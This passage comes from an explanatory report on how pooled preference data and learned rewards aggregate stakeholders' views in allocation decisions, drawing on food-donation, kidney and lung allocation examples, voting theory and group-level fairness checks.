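The Borda count uses only the order of each person's preferences, so nobody has to measure gains on a common scale. But it treats every step in a ranking as equally valuable. Moving from Q to R is worth 5 points to each person in the smallest group and 1 point to each person in the middle group, but it adds one Borda point per person in both groups.

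### How pooled answers can bury a minority

An organisation that pools answers chooses an aggregation rule, perhaps without realising it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when one Bradley–Terry reward is fitted to answers from people with different preferences, it ranks the options by Borda count. They define an option's Borda count as its average probability of being chosen over another option in a randomly drawn answer. The proof assumes unlimited answers, equal numbers of questions about each pair and a separate score for each option. A reward that is a weighted sum of attributes does not give each option a separate score, so it may not match the Borda ranking exactly.

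In the three-policy example, 60 of the 100 people prefer P to Q, 60 prefer P to R and 60 prefer Q to R. The best-fitting scores are about 1.31 for P, 1.00 for Q and 0.76 for R. If the smallest group valued R at 600 instead of 6, R would have by far the highest total value, but the answers and scores would not change. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, however many there are.

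The paper gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students. A reward fitted to everyone's feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. Most users gain slightly, while poorer students lose information that could determine whether they can afford college.

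Pooling does less harm when differences between people are noise. If people's utilities vary around the average in the same way for every option, the fitted scores usually rank the options by average utility. Pooling is riskiest when one group has an unusually large stake in one option, which is common in allocation.

The effect also appears in chatbot data. Some raters had picked the more helpful of two replies, and others the more harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested rewards fitted to these choices on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. A reward fitted to both sets of choices scored the harmful reply above a safe one for 25% of the prompts, compared with 4% for a reward fitted only to the harmlessness choices.

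The loss from using Borda is limited if people with stronger preferences also answer more consistently, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Under a model of this kind, *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proves that the total utility of the best option is at most

β(1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

times that of the Borda winner, where β measures how sharply choices respond to differences in value. The limit is about 2.6 when β is 2 and about 10 when β is 10. As β rises, even people with mild preferences answer consistently, so their answers reveal less about who cares most.

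Giving more weight to intense preferences caters to the people with the most extreme ones, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. It also gives everyone a reason to exaggerate.

### Averaging the weights

Averaging reward vectors is a form of the sum rule, because the average vector gives each applicant the average of everyone's scores. It therefore has the same problem of scale. A respondent with fitted weights of 12, 6 and 2 would count four times as much as one with 3, 1.5 and 0.5, even though they have the same priorities. Scaling all the vectors to the same length removes this difference.

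Even then, minorities get less than their share. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied a population with one majority and one minority. They measured disagreement by the angle between the two groups' reward vectors, from 0° for identical priorities to 180° for opposite ones. If differences between applicants are equally likely to point in any direction, a minority of 30% wins about 26% of disputed cases when the angle is 90°, about 13% when it is 150° and none when it is 180°.

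Strategic answers make this worse, because the majority can always report a vector that moves the average exactly where it wants. Feffer and colleagues find that whenever both groups settle on a fixed strategy, the majority wins every dispute.

Baharav and colleagues propose the angular mean, which minimises the average squared angle to people's vectors. With a 70% majority and a 30% minority, it lies 30% of the way, by angle, from the majority's vector to the minority's. They prove, under the same assumption about applicants, that in the long run each group will agree with a share of the pairwise rankings at least as large as its share of the population.

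Proportional agreement is not always a sensible compromise. Suppose 70% of people want to favour older applicants, 30% want to favour younger ones, and nobody cares about distance. The ordinary average always favours older applicants. The angular mean gives age a weight of about 0.59 and distance a weight of about 0.81, which can be positive or negative. Each group then gets its proportional share of agreement, but mostly because the system ranks people by distance, which neither group thinks should count.

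Baharav and colleagues compared five aggregation rules on kidney, food-donation and self-driving-car surveys. All five gave similar levels of agreement because respondents had fairly similar priorities. When the researchers kept only the two attributes that divided people most, the ordinary average gave at least one kidney respondent 0.3 times their proportional share, whereas the angular mean gave everyone at least 3.3 times theirs. A proportional share is a low standard, since it entitled each of the 404 kidney respondents to agree with only 1 in 404 pairwise rankings.

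### Virtual democracy

In virtual democracy, software learns a model of each person's preferences and uses it to predict how that person would vote on new cases. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, developed the approach for self-driving cars, using 18 million comparisons by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website. Their system has four steps:

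1. Collect each person's choices between pairs of options.
2. Learn a model of that person's preferences.
3. Merge all the models into one summary model.
4. When a new case arises, apply a voting rule to the preferences that the summary model predicts.

Noothigattu and colleagues merged the models by averaging their weights, because a car can't consult 1.3 million models in an emergency. They proved that common voting rules such as Borda would then all accept the same option, but the results match only because the averaging has already settled the disagreements. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) notes that averaging is common in work on virtual democracy, so a system called a virtual democracy may not hold a vote among individual models.

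An organisation with a few dozen voters and several seconds to decide can skip the merging step, but it then needs a voting rule that works even when some predictions are wrong. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) proves that the Borda rule is unlikely to reverse the order of two options whose true scores are far apart, whereas rules based on pairwise majorities can go wrong even when the majorities are large.

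For example, suppose there are ten options, and 55% of voters rank X first and Y second, while 45% rank Y first and X last. The models swap neighbouring options 20% of the time but never swap the top option with the bottom one. Only 80% of X's supporters, or 44% of all voters, then appear to prefer X, so Y wins the predicted majority vote. Under Borda, Y wins with or without these errors because 45% of voters rank X last, but this result overrules the majority that prefers X.

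### Food donations in Pittsburgh

412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, has volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Its staff chose a recipient for each donation by hand, and 20% of recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year building a voting system with 23 participants drawn from the staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors, but not from the people who eat the food.

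Participants first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation. The questions covered travel time, the number of clients, neighbourhood income, poverty and access to food, past donations and the type of food. A program fitted a weighted-sum model to each person's answers. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules, and 13 then answered another 50 to 100 questions to update their fitted models.

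The researchers showed these 15 people both models without saying which was which, along with cases where the models disagreed. Ten chose the fitted model and five chose their own rules. One man's rules matched only 76% of his answers to new questions, while the fitted model matched 90%. He still preferred his rules because he thought policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case choices. A staff member's written rules favoured poor areas, but her answers to the paired questions focused on travel time. She chose the fitted model because she thought it was more practical.

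For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the eligible organisations. If there are m organisations, a model gives m − k points to the one it ranks in position k, and the system adds up the points from all the models. All but one participant thought some groups should have more votes than others. The researchers averaged participants' suggestions and divided each group's votes equally among its models.

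| Group | Models | Share of votes | Share per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3% |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0% |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2% |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8% |

Participants gave staff the most votes because staff run the service and know all of it. As a result, one employee's model had about five times the influence of one recipient organisation's. Staff gave more weight to travel time and the date of the last donation than to most other attributes, while the other groups weighted the attributes more evenly. A volunteer who cared most about poverty and access to food said this difference lowered her trust in the organisation, though she still considered the algorithm fair.

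Lee and colleagues tested the system on 1,760 donations from March to August 2018. The Gini index in the table measures inequality in the number of donations each organisation got. It is 0 if every organisation got the same number and 100 if one got them all.

| Measure | Staff's choices | Voting system |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that got the fewest | About 5% | About 20% |
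| Median poverty rate in recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in recipients' areas | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Food went to more organisations and to poorer areas without longer journeys. Choosing at random among eligible organisations gave an even lower Gini index, 32, but did not favour poorer areas.

The test does not show how much of the improvement came from voting. Staff tended to choose organisations they had used recently, so any consistent formula that considered need and distance might have done better than they did. Baharav and colleagues' results for 19 of the food-donation models suggest that another aggregation rule would have represented the participants about equally well. The test also simulated giving each donation to the system's top choice, whereas the actual tool shows a dispatcher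 12 options and the dispatcher chooses.

Building separate models revealed differences between stakeholders that pooling would have hidden. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short journeys, but the models showed that some gave equal weight to recipients' needs. Staff also discovered that they disagreed about whether larger organisations should come first.

### Testing several rules before choosing one

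*Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) presents a framework for comparing aggregation rules on the same data. One model predicts what will happen after each possible action. Another model for each stakeholder predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much that stakeholder would value each action and outcome. Together, the models give each action an expected value for each stakeholder.

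The framework applies several rules to these expected values, including the sum, the Nash product, worst-off first and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which aims to give each stakeholder the same fraction of the best result they could get. The organisation then chooses and weights measures such as accuracy, profit and equal treatment of groups. The framework rescales each measure from 0 for the worst rule to 1 for the best, and selects the rule with the highest weighted total.

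Vineis and colleagues tried this on loan decisions, where the stakeholders were a bank, applicants and a regulator, and on home visits for infants, where they were a health-care provider, a policymaker and parents. Single-aim strategies tended to do well on accuracy but worse on fairness between groups. More training data and better predictions improved their accuracy and profit but did not clearly change how the compromise rules compared.

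The researchers wrote the stakeholders' rewards themselves and added random noise, so the results do not show what real applicants or parents would choose. The framework still depends on a value judgement, because someone has to weight the measures used to select the rule. The scores also depend on the best and worst candidate rules, so adding a poor rule to the list can change which of the others wins.

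### Allocating while learning who benefits

A welfare function turns everyone's benefits into one number for the whole population. The sum, the Nash product and the lowest value are all special cases of the weighted power mean:

M = (Σ w_i · u_i^q)^(1/q)

Here u_i is person i's benefit, and the weights w_i add up to 1. Setting q = 1 gives the sum rule, and the limit as q approaches 0 gives the Nash product. As q falls towards minus infinity, only the worst-off person counts. In the three-policy example, with everyone weighted equally, P wins from q = 1 down to about 0.7, Q wins from there to about −0.6, and R wins below that.

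*Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh, 2026) uses such functions when an organisation repeatedly allocates a good, such as tutoring or health-worker visits, without knowing how much each person will benefit. Its algorithm, SWF-UCB, sets each person's chance of getting help in the next round. It estimates each person's benefit optimistically, then finds the chances that would maximise welfare if those estimates were right. After each round, it updates the estimates for the people who got help. The optimistic estimates favour people whose benefit is still uncertain, as does the bonus in Almasi and Anahideh's method.

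Pardeshi and colleagues prove that the total welfare lost while learning grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves the average loss per round. The guarantee covers the power mean and two other families of welfare functions, but the organisation has to choose which function to use.

The choice of rule can have surprising effects. Suppose a programme has one tutoring place a week, worth 8 points to Ana and 2 to Ben. The sum rule gives Ana the place every week, and the Nash product gives each of them half the weeks. Worst-off first gives Ana 20% of the weeks and Ben 80%, so that each gains an average of 1.6 points a week. Ben gets more tutoring because he benefits less from it. This happens even if he is already the better student, because the rule counts only benefits from the programme and ignores how well off people are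 otherwise.

### No rule is neutral

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule for three or more options can meet a few reasonable conditions at once. The conditions are that the group should prefer one option to another if everyone in it does, that its choice between two options should not depend on what people think of a third, and that no single person should always decide.

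Borda violates the condition about third options. Suppose someone adds a policy to the three-policy example that everyone likes very slightly less than Q. Q gains a point from everyone, but P gains points only from its supporters, because its opponents rank the new policy above P. Q now wins by 200 points to 180. Whoever writes the list of options can therefore influence the result without changing anyone's preferences.

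The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Vineis and colleagues cite alongside Arrow's, shows that voting rules also give people reasons to misreport their preferences. With the original three policies, the middle group could pretend to prefer Q to R. Q would then beat P by 130 Borda points to 120, and the group would get a policy it values at 6 instead of one it values at 2. Lee and colleagues think this is unlikely in Pittsburgh, because each model votes on many unpredictable donations. But a food pantry in a poor area could benefit from exaggerating how much poverty should count.

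Rules that use the size of people's gains avoid Arrow's result, but they need comparisons between people that no survey can fully verify. Letting stakeholders choose the rule isn't neutral either, because someone has to decide how to combine their views about it. In Pittsburgh, participants suggested group weights, but the researchers chose to average those suggestions and to use the Borda count. When the researchers asked about alternatives to Borda, some participants couldn't think of any.

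No rule is neutral, which is a reason to choose one openly, but some rules suit a given programme better than others. A programme with a legal duty to guarantee everyone a minimum has a reason to put the worst-off first. One that has only asked people which option they prefer can't claim to have maximised total welfare. An organisation can state its rule and its reasons before it sees the results, then publish the policies the other rules would have given. If every rule gives the same policy, the choice of rule matters little. If they give different policies, as they do for P, Q and R, the organisation has to defend the loss that its choice causes. Under P, ten people get a policy worth nothing to them, and under R, sixty people get 4 points instead of 10.

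## Checking whose preferences a learned reward reflects

A learned reward can predict most people's answers and still reflect mainly one group's priorities. Analysts can run seven checks for this, starting with who answered and ending with the decisions the reward produces. Most also work on weights recovered from past decisions, with decision-makers in place of respondents. In the formulas below, g is a group, such as patients or older people.

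A US survey about kidneys illustrates several of the checks. In early 2022, the US transplant network, OPTN, asked people to help set the weights for a new kidney score, using AHP as it had for lungs in 2020. Participants compared eight kinds of patient in pairs, such as a child and a prior living donor (someone who once donated an organ). *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports the results.

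### Who answered and who is affected

The first check compares each group's share of the respondents with its share of the people the rule affects:

representation of g = (share of respondents in g) / (share of affected people in g)

The table shows who took part in the kidney survey. A value of 1 means a group answered in proportion to its size, and a value of 0.2 means it has a fifth of the influence its size would give it. The numbers of people are estimates from the published percentages, and the last column applies if all six groups count equally.

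| Group | Share of 431 participants | People | Weight of one person, relative to a hospital professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant hospital professionals | 65% | 280 | 1 |
| Other transplant, medical or research professionals | 11% | 47 | 6 |
| Patients | 10% | 43 | 6.5 |
| Organ procurement staff | 8% | 34 | 8 |
| Tissue-matching laboratory staff | 6% | 26 | 11 |
| General public and others | 1% | 4 | 65 |

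The rule affects patients most directly, but they made up only a tenth of participants. Most people in the patient group were transplant recipients or recipients' relatives, so people still waiting for a transplant made up an even smaller share. Larkin warns that the overall results lean towards the views of hospital professionals, and also reports results with the six groups weighted equally.

Equal weighting makes the results less precise, because a few people then count for a great deal. A standard formula estimates how many equally weighted people would give the same precision:

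effective sample = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

With six equally weighted groups, the effective sample size is 36 divided by the sum of 1/n over the groups, where n is the number of people in each group. The sum is about 0.36, so the effective sample size is about 100 instead of 431. The four or so members of the public account for two-thirds of that sum.

Equal weighting also leaves professionals with two-thirds of the weight, down from about 90%, because four of the six groups are professionals. Giving professionals, patients and the public a third each would correct this, but it would cut the effective sample size to about 33, so weighting can't replace recruiting more patients and members of the public.

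Sypek, Howell and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,082 members of the Australian public for *Healthcare professional and community preferences in deceased donor kidney allocation*, using quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and state to match the population. They wanted the general community's views because it supplies the donors. But only 48 respondents were on dialysis or had a transplant, and 70% said they knew little or nothing about transplants. The sample therefore represents possible donors well but patients poorly, and someone has to decide which group the denominator should count.

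This check can't show what the missing people would have said. Their preferences aren't in the answers, so a reward fitted without them can easily pass checks 2 to 5. Stanford's *Whose?*, a chapter in an online textbook on learning from human preferences, recommends setting a minimum number of respondents for each group, even though this may take more questions to reach the same overall accuracy.

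### Fitting a separate reward for each group

The second check fits one reward to a group's answers and another to everyone else's, scales each set of weights to add up to 1, and measures how far apart they are:

difference for g = ½ × Σ |weight from g − weight from everyone else|

The sum runs over all attributes, and the result is the share of total weight that would have to move to turn one set into the other. For the need-heavy and benefit-heavy weights in the four-applicant example, this share is ½ × (0.4 + 0.4 + 0) = 0.4. A large difference means no single set of weights can represent both groups well.

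In the kidney survey, the groups broadly agreed on which factors mattered most and least. Medical urgency ranked first on average, and living near the donor hospital ranked last. For kidneys, "medically urgent" means that a patient is about to lose all access to dialysis. According to the meeting summary in OPTN (2022), the kidney committee's chair noted that patients and the public emphasised prior living donors more than other groups did, and medical urgency less. Another member noted that the public also cared more about long waiting times.

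OPTN (2022) reported that organ procurement staff, who arrange for donated organs to reach patients, gave children a weight of 11.5%, compared with 16.5% among all participants. The staff also gave more weight than others to nearby patients. One member of the procurement committee thought the differences from the overall results were very small, and said they had answered with the practicalities of transporting a kidney in mind.

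Staff described the same results in two ways. In April, Larkin wrote that the analysis "revealed variability in the weights" between groups. In August, Larkin and White (2022) wrote in *Update on Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata* that it "revealed general consistency". Neither description is clearly wrong, because nobody had said beforehand how large a difference would matter. In the four-applicant example, moving only five percentage points of weight was enough to replace both recipients. An organisation should decide how large a difference matters before it sees the weights.

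Small groups make this check unreliable. *Who should be prioritized for renal transplantation?* surveyed 113 health-care professionals, which was enough to estimate their overall preferences. But the sample included too few kidney doctors to show how their views differed from patients', even though these doctors help decide who gets a kidney. One way to test for noise is to shuffle the group labels among respondents many times and recalculate the difference each time. If the shuffled groups often differ as much as the real ones, chance could explain the result.

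The groups that an organisation records may also hide the main disagreement. Sypek and colleagues asked people to pick the most and least important principles from short lists drawn from a total of 29. The public ranked priority for those waiting longest first. Professionals ranked first the principle of giving the kidneys likely to last longest to the patients likely to live longest. But a statistical model that looked for clusters of similar answers found three within the public:

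- About 42% mainly wanted to help the worst-off, such as the sickest patients.
- About 30% favoured the young and people likely to survive longest.
- About 29% mainly wanted equal access for disadvantaged groups and for men and women.

People in the cluster that favoured the young were more likely to be over 50 than people in the other two clusters, so self-interest doesn't explain their view. A single set of weights for "the public" would not accurately describe any of the three clusters.

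Weights can also differ because people understood the question differently, and comparing the weights can't separate this from a difference in values. The kidney committee's vice chair wondered whether some participants had misunderstood "medical urgency". OPTN (2022) records that a member of its Patient Affairs Committee similarly thought the public might have favoured children, prior living donors and long waits because those were easier to understand than the clinical attributes. Four days after the survey opened, staff changed its wording to clarify that choosing a nearby patient meant passing over one who was a very long flight away.

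### Held-out agreement for each group

The third check tests the pooled reward on answers that the analyst set aside before fitting it:

agreement for g = (g's held-out answers that the reward predicts correctly) / (all of g's held-out answers)

Suppose 80% of respondents belong to a group that chooses A over B nine times in ten, and the other 20% belong to a group that chooses B nine times in ten. A reward that ranks A above B matches 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, or 74%, of all answers. That might look acceptable, but the reward matches 90% of the first group's answers and only 10% of the second's.

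Low agreement is not always a sign that a reward neglects a group. If a group's members split 55 to 45 on a pair, no reward can agree with more than 55% of their answers. It is more useful to compare the pooled reward with one fitted only to that group:

shortfall for g = agreement of g's own reward − agreement of the pooled reward

In the example, the second group's own reward would rank B higher and match 90% of the group's answers, so the group's shortfall is 80 percentage points. The first group has no shortfall.

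A reward's overall agreement with a group can be high even when it mispredicts most of that group's answers on disputed pairs. Suppose nine out of ten test questions are about pairs on which both groups agree, and the reward predicts 95% of those answers. The tenth question is always about A and B, where the reward predicts 90% of the first group's answers but only 10% of the second's. Overall agreement is then 94.5% for the first group and 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 10% = 86.5% for the second. Because the overall figures differ by only 8 percentage points, analysts should report agreement on disputed pairs separately.

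They should also set aside whole people, not just some of each person's answers. Otherwise the test measures how well the reward predicts the answers of people it has already learned from. The results are also less reliable for small groups. With 50 held-out answers and a true agreement rate of 75%, chance alone would typically shift the measured rate by about 6 percentage points, and by more if the answers came from only a few people.

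A reward that keeps learning from its users needs this check after every update. The Stanford chapter describes a cycle in which a system learns little about a group and serves it badly, so its members stop using the system and provide even less data. Average agreement can rise as they leave, because the remaining users are the ones whose preferences the system already predicts well.

High agreement shows only that a reward reproduces people's answers. In comments at the end of the Australian survey, some people wrote that patients with tattoos should get lower priority or no kidney. A reward that penalised tattoos would agree well with these respondents but would still be unjust.

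### Removing a group or changing its weight

The fourth check refits the reward without a group and looks at what moves:

effect of g = pooled weights − weights fitted without g

When the pooled weights are an average of individual weights, leaving a group out changes them by the group's share of respondents multiplied by the difference between its weights and everyone else's. Procurement staff made up 7.9% of participants in the kidney survey. If the overall weight of 16.5% for children is a simple average, leaving these staff out would raise it only to about 16.9%.

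By the same arithmetic, the public, as the smallest group, had very little influence. If its weight on some attribute were 20 points higher than everyone else's, removing it would change the overall weight by 0.2 points. Removing hospital professionals would change the overall weight by more than 3 points even if they differed from everyone else by only 5 points. It is a bad sign if removing a group with distinctive priorities changes almost nothing, because that group had no real influence on the result. It is also a bad sign if removing one group changes the order of the attributes, because the order then depends on how many of its members happened to reply.

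Reweighting shows how the result would change if a group had a different share. If six groups had equal shares, a 20-point difference in the weight the public gives an attribute would change the overall weight by more than 3 points instead of 0.2. But each of the four or so members of the public would then carry about 4% of the total. If one of them raised an attribute's weight by 24 points, perhaps after misreading a question, the overall weight would rise by one point.

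When Larkin averaged the six groups' rankings, medical urgency came first and proximity last, so those two positions probably don't depend much on how the groups are weighted. The order of children and prior living donors might depend on the weights. Participants as a whole were split when they compared the two directly, but several members of the Patient Affairs Committee wanted prior living donors to come first. An organisation that finds such a tie can report both orders instead of choosing one based on the number of replies. The check can show that group weights matter, but it can't determine which weights are right.

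### Allocating under each group's own reward

Differences in weights matter only if they change who gets the good. The fifth check allocates the same places to the same applicants twice, once with the pooled reward and once with the group's own. It then calculates two figures:

recipients who change = 1 − (people chosen both times) / (number of places)

loss for g = 1 − V_g(pooled allocation) / V_g(own best allocation)

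V_g is the total score of an allocation's recipients under the group's own weights.

If half the stakeholders hold the need-heavy weights in the four-applicant example (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and half hold the benefit-heavy ones (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), the average is (0.4, 0.5, 0.1).

| Applicant | Score under need-heavy weights | Score under benefit-heavy weights | Score under average weights |
|---|---|---|---|
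| A | **0.65** | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.59 | **0.59** | **0.59** |
| C | 0.51 | **0.75** | **0.63** |
| D | **0.63** | 0.51 | 0.57 |

The average weights give the same choice as the benefit-heavy weights, B and C, so the half of the stakeholders with benefit-heavy weights loses nothing. The other half would choose A and D, which are worth 0.65 + 0.63 = 1.28 under its own weights. B and C are worth 0.59 + 0.51 = 1.10 under those weights, so its loss is 1 − 1.10/1.28, or 14%.

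By this group's need-heavy weights, the compromise is worse than a lottery, since choosing two applicants at random would be worth 1.19 on average. The 14% loss does not show this because the percentage depends on where the scores start. Adding 1 to every applicant's score would change nobody's ranking but cut the loss to 5%. Analysts should therefore report the value of a lottery alongside the loss.

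OPTN's kidney and pancreas committees simulated the effects of different kidney weights. Larkin and White describe five scenarios: current policy, weights close to the survey results, and three variations. One raised the weight on results after a transplant from 10% to 40%, another raised the weight on proximity from 10% to 30%, and the third gave proximity more weight for hard-to-place kidneys. Miller, Weaver and colleagues (2023) reported further results from these simulations in *Analysis Report Addendum for the Data Request*. The scenarios could show the effects of changing priorities, but none used the weights of a single group, such as patients, so they couldn't show how much each group lost by sharing a score with the others.

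Computing time is no longer a good reason to leave this out. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* describes a new algorithm that simulates a year of kidney allocation in about 15 seconds, down from more than six hours. Running the simulation once for each of the six groups would take about a minute and a half.

The loss measures how far an allocation falls short of what a group wants for everyone, not what the group's own members receive. If adult patients want kidneys to go to children first, an allocation can match their preferences perfectly without giving any of them a kidney. Errors in the group's own weights also make the loss less accurate, so a loss based on four people's answers means very little.

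### Comparing results by group

The sixth check is to measure what happens to the groups themselves. *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems* (Jo, Tang and colleagues, 2022) proposes measures for each stage of a system such as the one that allocates housing in Los Angeles. The table gives four of them, with P standing for probability.

| Measure | What should be equal for every group g | What a bad result looks like |
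|---|---|---|
| Parity in allocation | P(gets help), given g | One group gets housing less often |
| Conditional parity in allocation | P(gets help), given g and the vulnerability score | Equally vulnerable people have different chances |
| Equalized faithfulness | P(gets something other than what staff recommended), given g and the recommendation | Landlords turn away more people from one group |
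| Parity in outcomes | P(good outcome), given g | One group returns to homelessness more often |

Measuring the stages separately shows where a gap arises. Jo and colleagues cite caseworkers in Los Angeles who saw Black clients recommended for housing but left without a home because no landlord would accept them. Changing the reward's weights would not correct the landlords' behaviour. They also cite a 2018 report by the city's homelessness agency, which found that the system matched Black and white people to housing at equal rates but that Black people returned to homelessness more often.

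Such conflicts are common. Suppose two groups of 100 people compete for 60 places in a housing programme. Group 1 has 30 people at high risk and group 2 has 70. Without a place, 25% of high-risk people and 75% of the others will have a home a year later. A place raises a high-risk person's chance to 65%. The table compares three rules that give every place to someone at high risk. Each cell shows group 1, then group 2.

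| Rule | Places | Chance of a place for a high-risk person | Expected number with a home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates of help | 30 and 30 | 100% and 43% | 72 and 52 |
| Equal chances at equal risk | 18 and 42 | 60% and 60% | 67 and 57 |
| Equal outcomes | 5 and 55 | 17% and 79% | 62 and 62 |

Under all three rules, 124 people have a home, so the rules are equally efficient. They differ only in what they make equal, and each fails the other two rules' tests of equality. Even with 100 places, enough for everyone at high risk, more people would have a home in group 1 (72) than in group 2 (68), because group 2 has more people at high risk and help doesn't remove all of that risk.

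Jo and colleagues prove that equal rates of help lead to equal outcomes only when

p × (gain in group 2 − gain in group 1) = baseline in group 1 − baseline in group 2

Here p is the share of each group that gets help, the baseline is the chance of a good outcome without help, and the gain is how much that chance rises with help. The formula treats the people who get help as typical of their group. If the baselines are 60% in group 1 and 40% in group 2, and 30% of each group gets help, the gain in group 2 would have to be about 67 percentage points higher than in group 1. Officials can choose p within their budget, but not the baselines or gains.

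Similar proofs show that rules that treat people with the same vulnerability score alike usually leave outcomes unequal, even if the score predicts risk perfectly for every group. Considering how much each person would gain can narrow the gap, but the most vulnerable people may no longer come first. Using group membership can narrow the gap further and sometimes close it, but anti-discrimination laws usually forbid this.

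The two Los Angeles policymakers who disagreed about racial fairness faced this kind of conflict. Jo and colleagues report that stakeholders in the city want fairness in recommendations, allocation and outcomes, and conclude that the city probably can't have all three. Officials therefore need to choose a fairness measure before running this check, because otherwise they could pick whichever one makes the system look fair.

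By 2023, the kidney committee had defined some of its goals as outcomes for particular groups (OPTN, 2023). It wanted patients to have equal access regardless of how many donors their immune systems would reject, but it wanted children and prior living donors to have high priority. Equal rates of access would meet the first goal but not the second.

Results by group can't show whose preferences produced them. The chair of OPTN's Living Donor Committee said that living donors often agree that sicker patients should come before them. A rule that gave living donors fewer kidneys for that reason would reflect their preferences, even though they would appear disadvantaged in a comparison of results.

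### Showing participants the decisions

The last check takes the decisions back to the people who answered the survey:

acceptance by g = (decisions that g's members accept) / (decisions they see)

Most of the decisions should be ones where the pooled reward and the group's own reward disagree, since people will accept the easy ones anyway. Participants also need to see the overall results, such as how many children and older people would get a kidney. The result is bad if a group rejects many decisions that other groups accept, or accepts each decision separately but objects to the overall pattern.

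OPTN did part of this step. According to its *Kidney Meeting Summary* (2022), it asked the Patient Affairs Committee and the procurement committee to explain why their groups might differ from others, and planned for the kidney and pancreas committees to repeat the exercise after discussing the results. However, the committees saw weights and comparisons but no list of patients who would gain or lose.

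The Patient Affairs Committee's discussion suggests that seeing results could change people's answers. Survey participants were supposed to ignore how common each kind of patient was, but one committee member argued for putting prior living donors above children partly because so few prior donors need a transplant that children would hardly be affected. Others pointed out that the priority encourages people to donate. By the end of the meeting, members believed their rankings would change, and they asked to take the survey again. They also agreed that the committee did not represent people on the kidney waiting list, so repeating the survey with the same members would not have made the respondents more representative.

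Participants can also accept a decision out of deference. Many respondents in the Australian survey felt unqualified to decide who should get a kidney and wanted to leave it to doctors. Researchers can test for this by showing some participants the real decision and others the reverse, without telling them which one they are seeing. If 80% accept the real decisions and 75% accept the reversed ones, the high acceptance rate is weak evidence that the reward reflects participants' views.

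People who reject a decision should be able to say whether they object to a weight, an attribute or a mistake in the record, because each needs a different correction. The kidney survey's participants had not yet had this chance by July 2025, when OPTN's *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (2025) listed work on the new score as paused. Until the score is in use, they can only be shown simulated decisions.

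## US lung allocation, from survey to revised weights

Until March 2023, OPTN ranked lung candidates within each distance zone mainly by a score in which urgency counted for two-thirds and expected survival after a transplant for one-third. In 2019 its lung committee, which includes transplant doctors and patient representatives, began designing a single points score to replace this system. The committee's two sources for the weights were the old policy's decisions and a survey.

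### The old policy's weights and the survey's

RTI International, a research firm, applied revealed preference analysis to records of how the network had ranked candidates for adult donors' lungs. Between August and early October 2020, 196 people completed an AHP survey covering six attributes, which took them eight minutes on average. Transplant hospital professionals made up 44% of participants and patients 31%. Committee members did the same exercise separately.

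The first three columns of weights in the table come from Alcorn's *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* (2020). In the survey column, six groups of participants count equally. The last column shows the score that took effect in March 2023.

| Attribute | Old policy | Lung committee | Survey | Score adopted in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7% | 27% | 18% | 25% |
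| Survival after a transplant | 3% | 10% | 19% | 25% |
| Age (under 18 or adult) | 4% | 26% | 22% | 20% |
| Being hard to match (blood type, antibodies, height) | 5% | 10% (probably 19%) | 18% | 15% |
| Having once donated an organ | – | 9% | 11% | 5% |
| Distance from the donor | 81% | 9% | 10% | 10% |

The committee's column adds up to only 91%. The 10% for hard-to-match patients is probably a misprint for 19%, because Alcorn also reports that the committee gave 54% of the weight to equity and 46% to utility, and only 19% produces that split.

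The 81% for distance also reflects an extreme comparison, between a candidate at the donor's hospital and one 4,415 nautical miles (about 5,080 miles) away, which may be too far to send a lung at all. Alcorn notes that over less extreme distances, distance still outweighed every other attribute but had far less than 81% of the weight. As a rough example, if priority fell linearly with distance, a gap of 500 nautical miles would be worth 81 × 500 / 4,415, or about 9 points. Distance would then account for about a third of the new total.

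Participants also divided the weight between urgency and survival, the two parts of the old score. Members of the general public gave urgency 36% and survival 64%, almost the reverse of the old 67% and 33%. Hospital professionals came closest to the old weights, at 56% and 44%, but every group wanted survival to count for more than it did.

Other disagreements were narrower. Hospital professionals were the only group to rank urgency first among the six attributes. Organ procurement staff ranked prior living donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last.

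In the survey, survival meant living at least one year after a transplant. One participant objected that a year was too short, and another said they would have voted differently if the question had been about longer-term outcomes. The adopted score uses expected survival over five years, so the weight on survival applies to a different attribute from the one participants judged.

### How the committee chose the weights

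The committee planned to compare the two sets of results with its own priorities and federal requirements, then choose a set of weights to simulate before writing a policy. Its final weights match none of the other columns.

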